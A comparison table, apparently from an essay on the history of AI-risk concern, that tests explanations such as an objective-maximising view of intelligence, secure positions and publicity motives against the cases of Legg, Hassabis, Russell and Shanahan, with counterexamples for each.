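| Explanation | Legg | Hassabis | Russell | Shanahan | Evidence against it |
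|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw intelligence as maximising an objective | Fits | Unclear | Fits, but he held the view long before his alarm | Weak fit, more interested in kinds of mind | Hutter and most of the field shared the view |
| Early contact with people concerned about the risk | Order unclear | Order unclear | His question came first, contact sharpened it | Order unclear | Goertzel had close contact and disagreed |
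| Knew arguments that peers had not met | Fits | Probably fits | Fits | Fits | Ng and Etzioni served on the AAAI panel |
| Acted on abstract argument | Partly, doubted abstract safety work | Partly, negotiated over AGI before it existed | Fits best | Fits | Hutter recommended no action; risk of circularity |
| Secure position | Does not fit, warned as a student | Fits, but he was reassuring in public | Fits | Fits | LeCun was secure and unworried |
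| Talk of danger as advertising | Does not fit, warned before he had a company | Does not fit, played the danger down | No company | Had a book to promote, but no company | DeepMind's public statements in 2015 |
| Selection by journalists and advocates | Explains his fame, not his thesis | Explains little, already famous for DeepMind | Explains little, already eminent | Explains some of his prominence | Grace found concern in a sample chosen without regard to fame |
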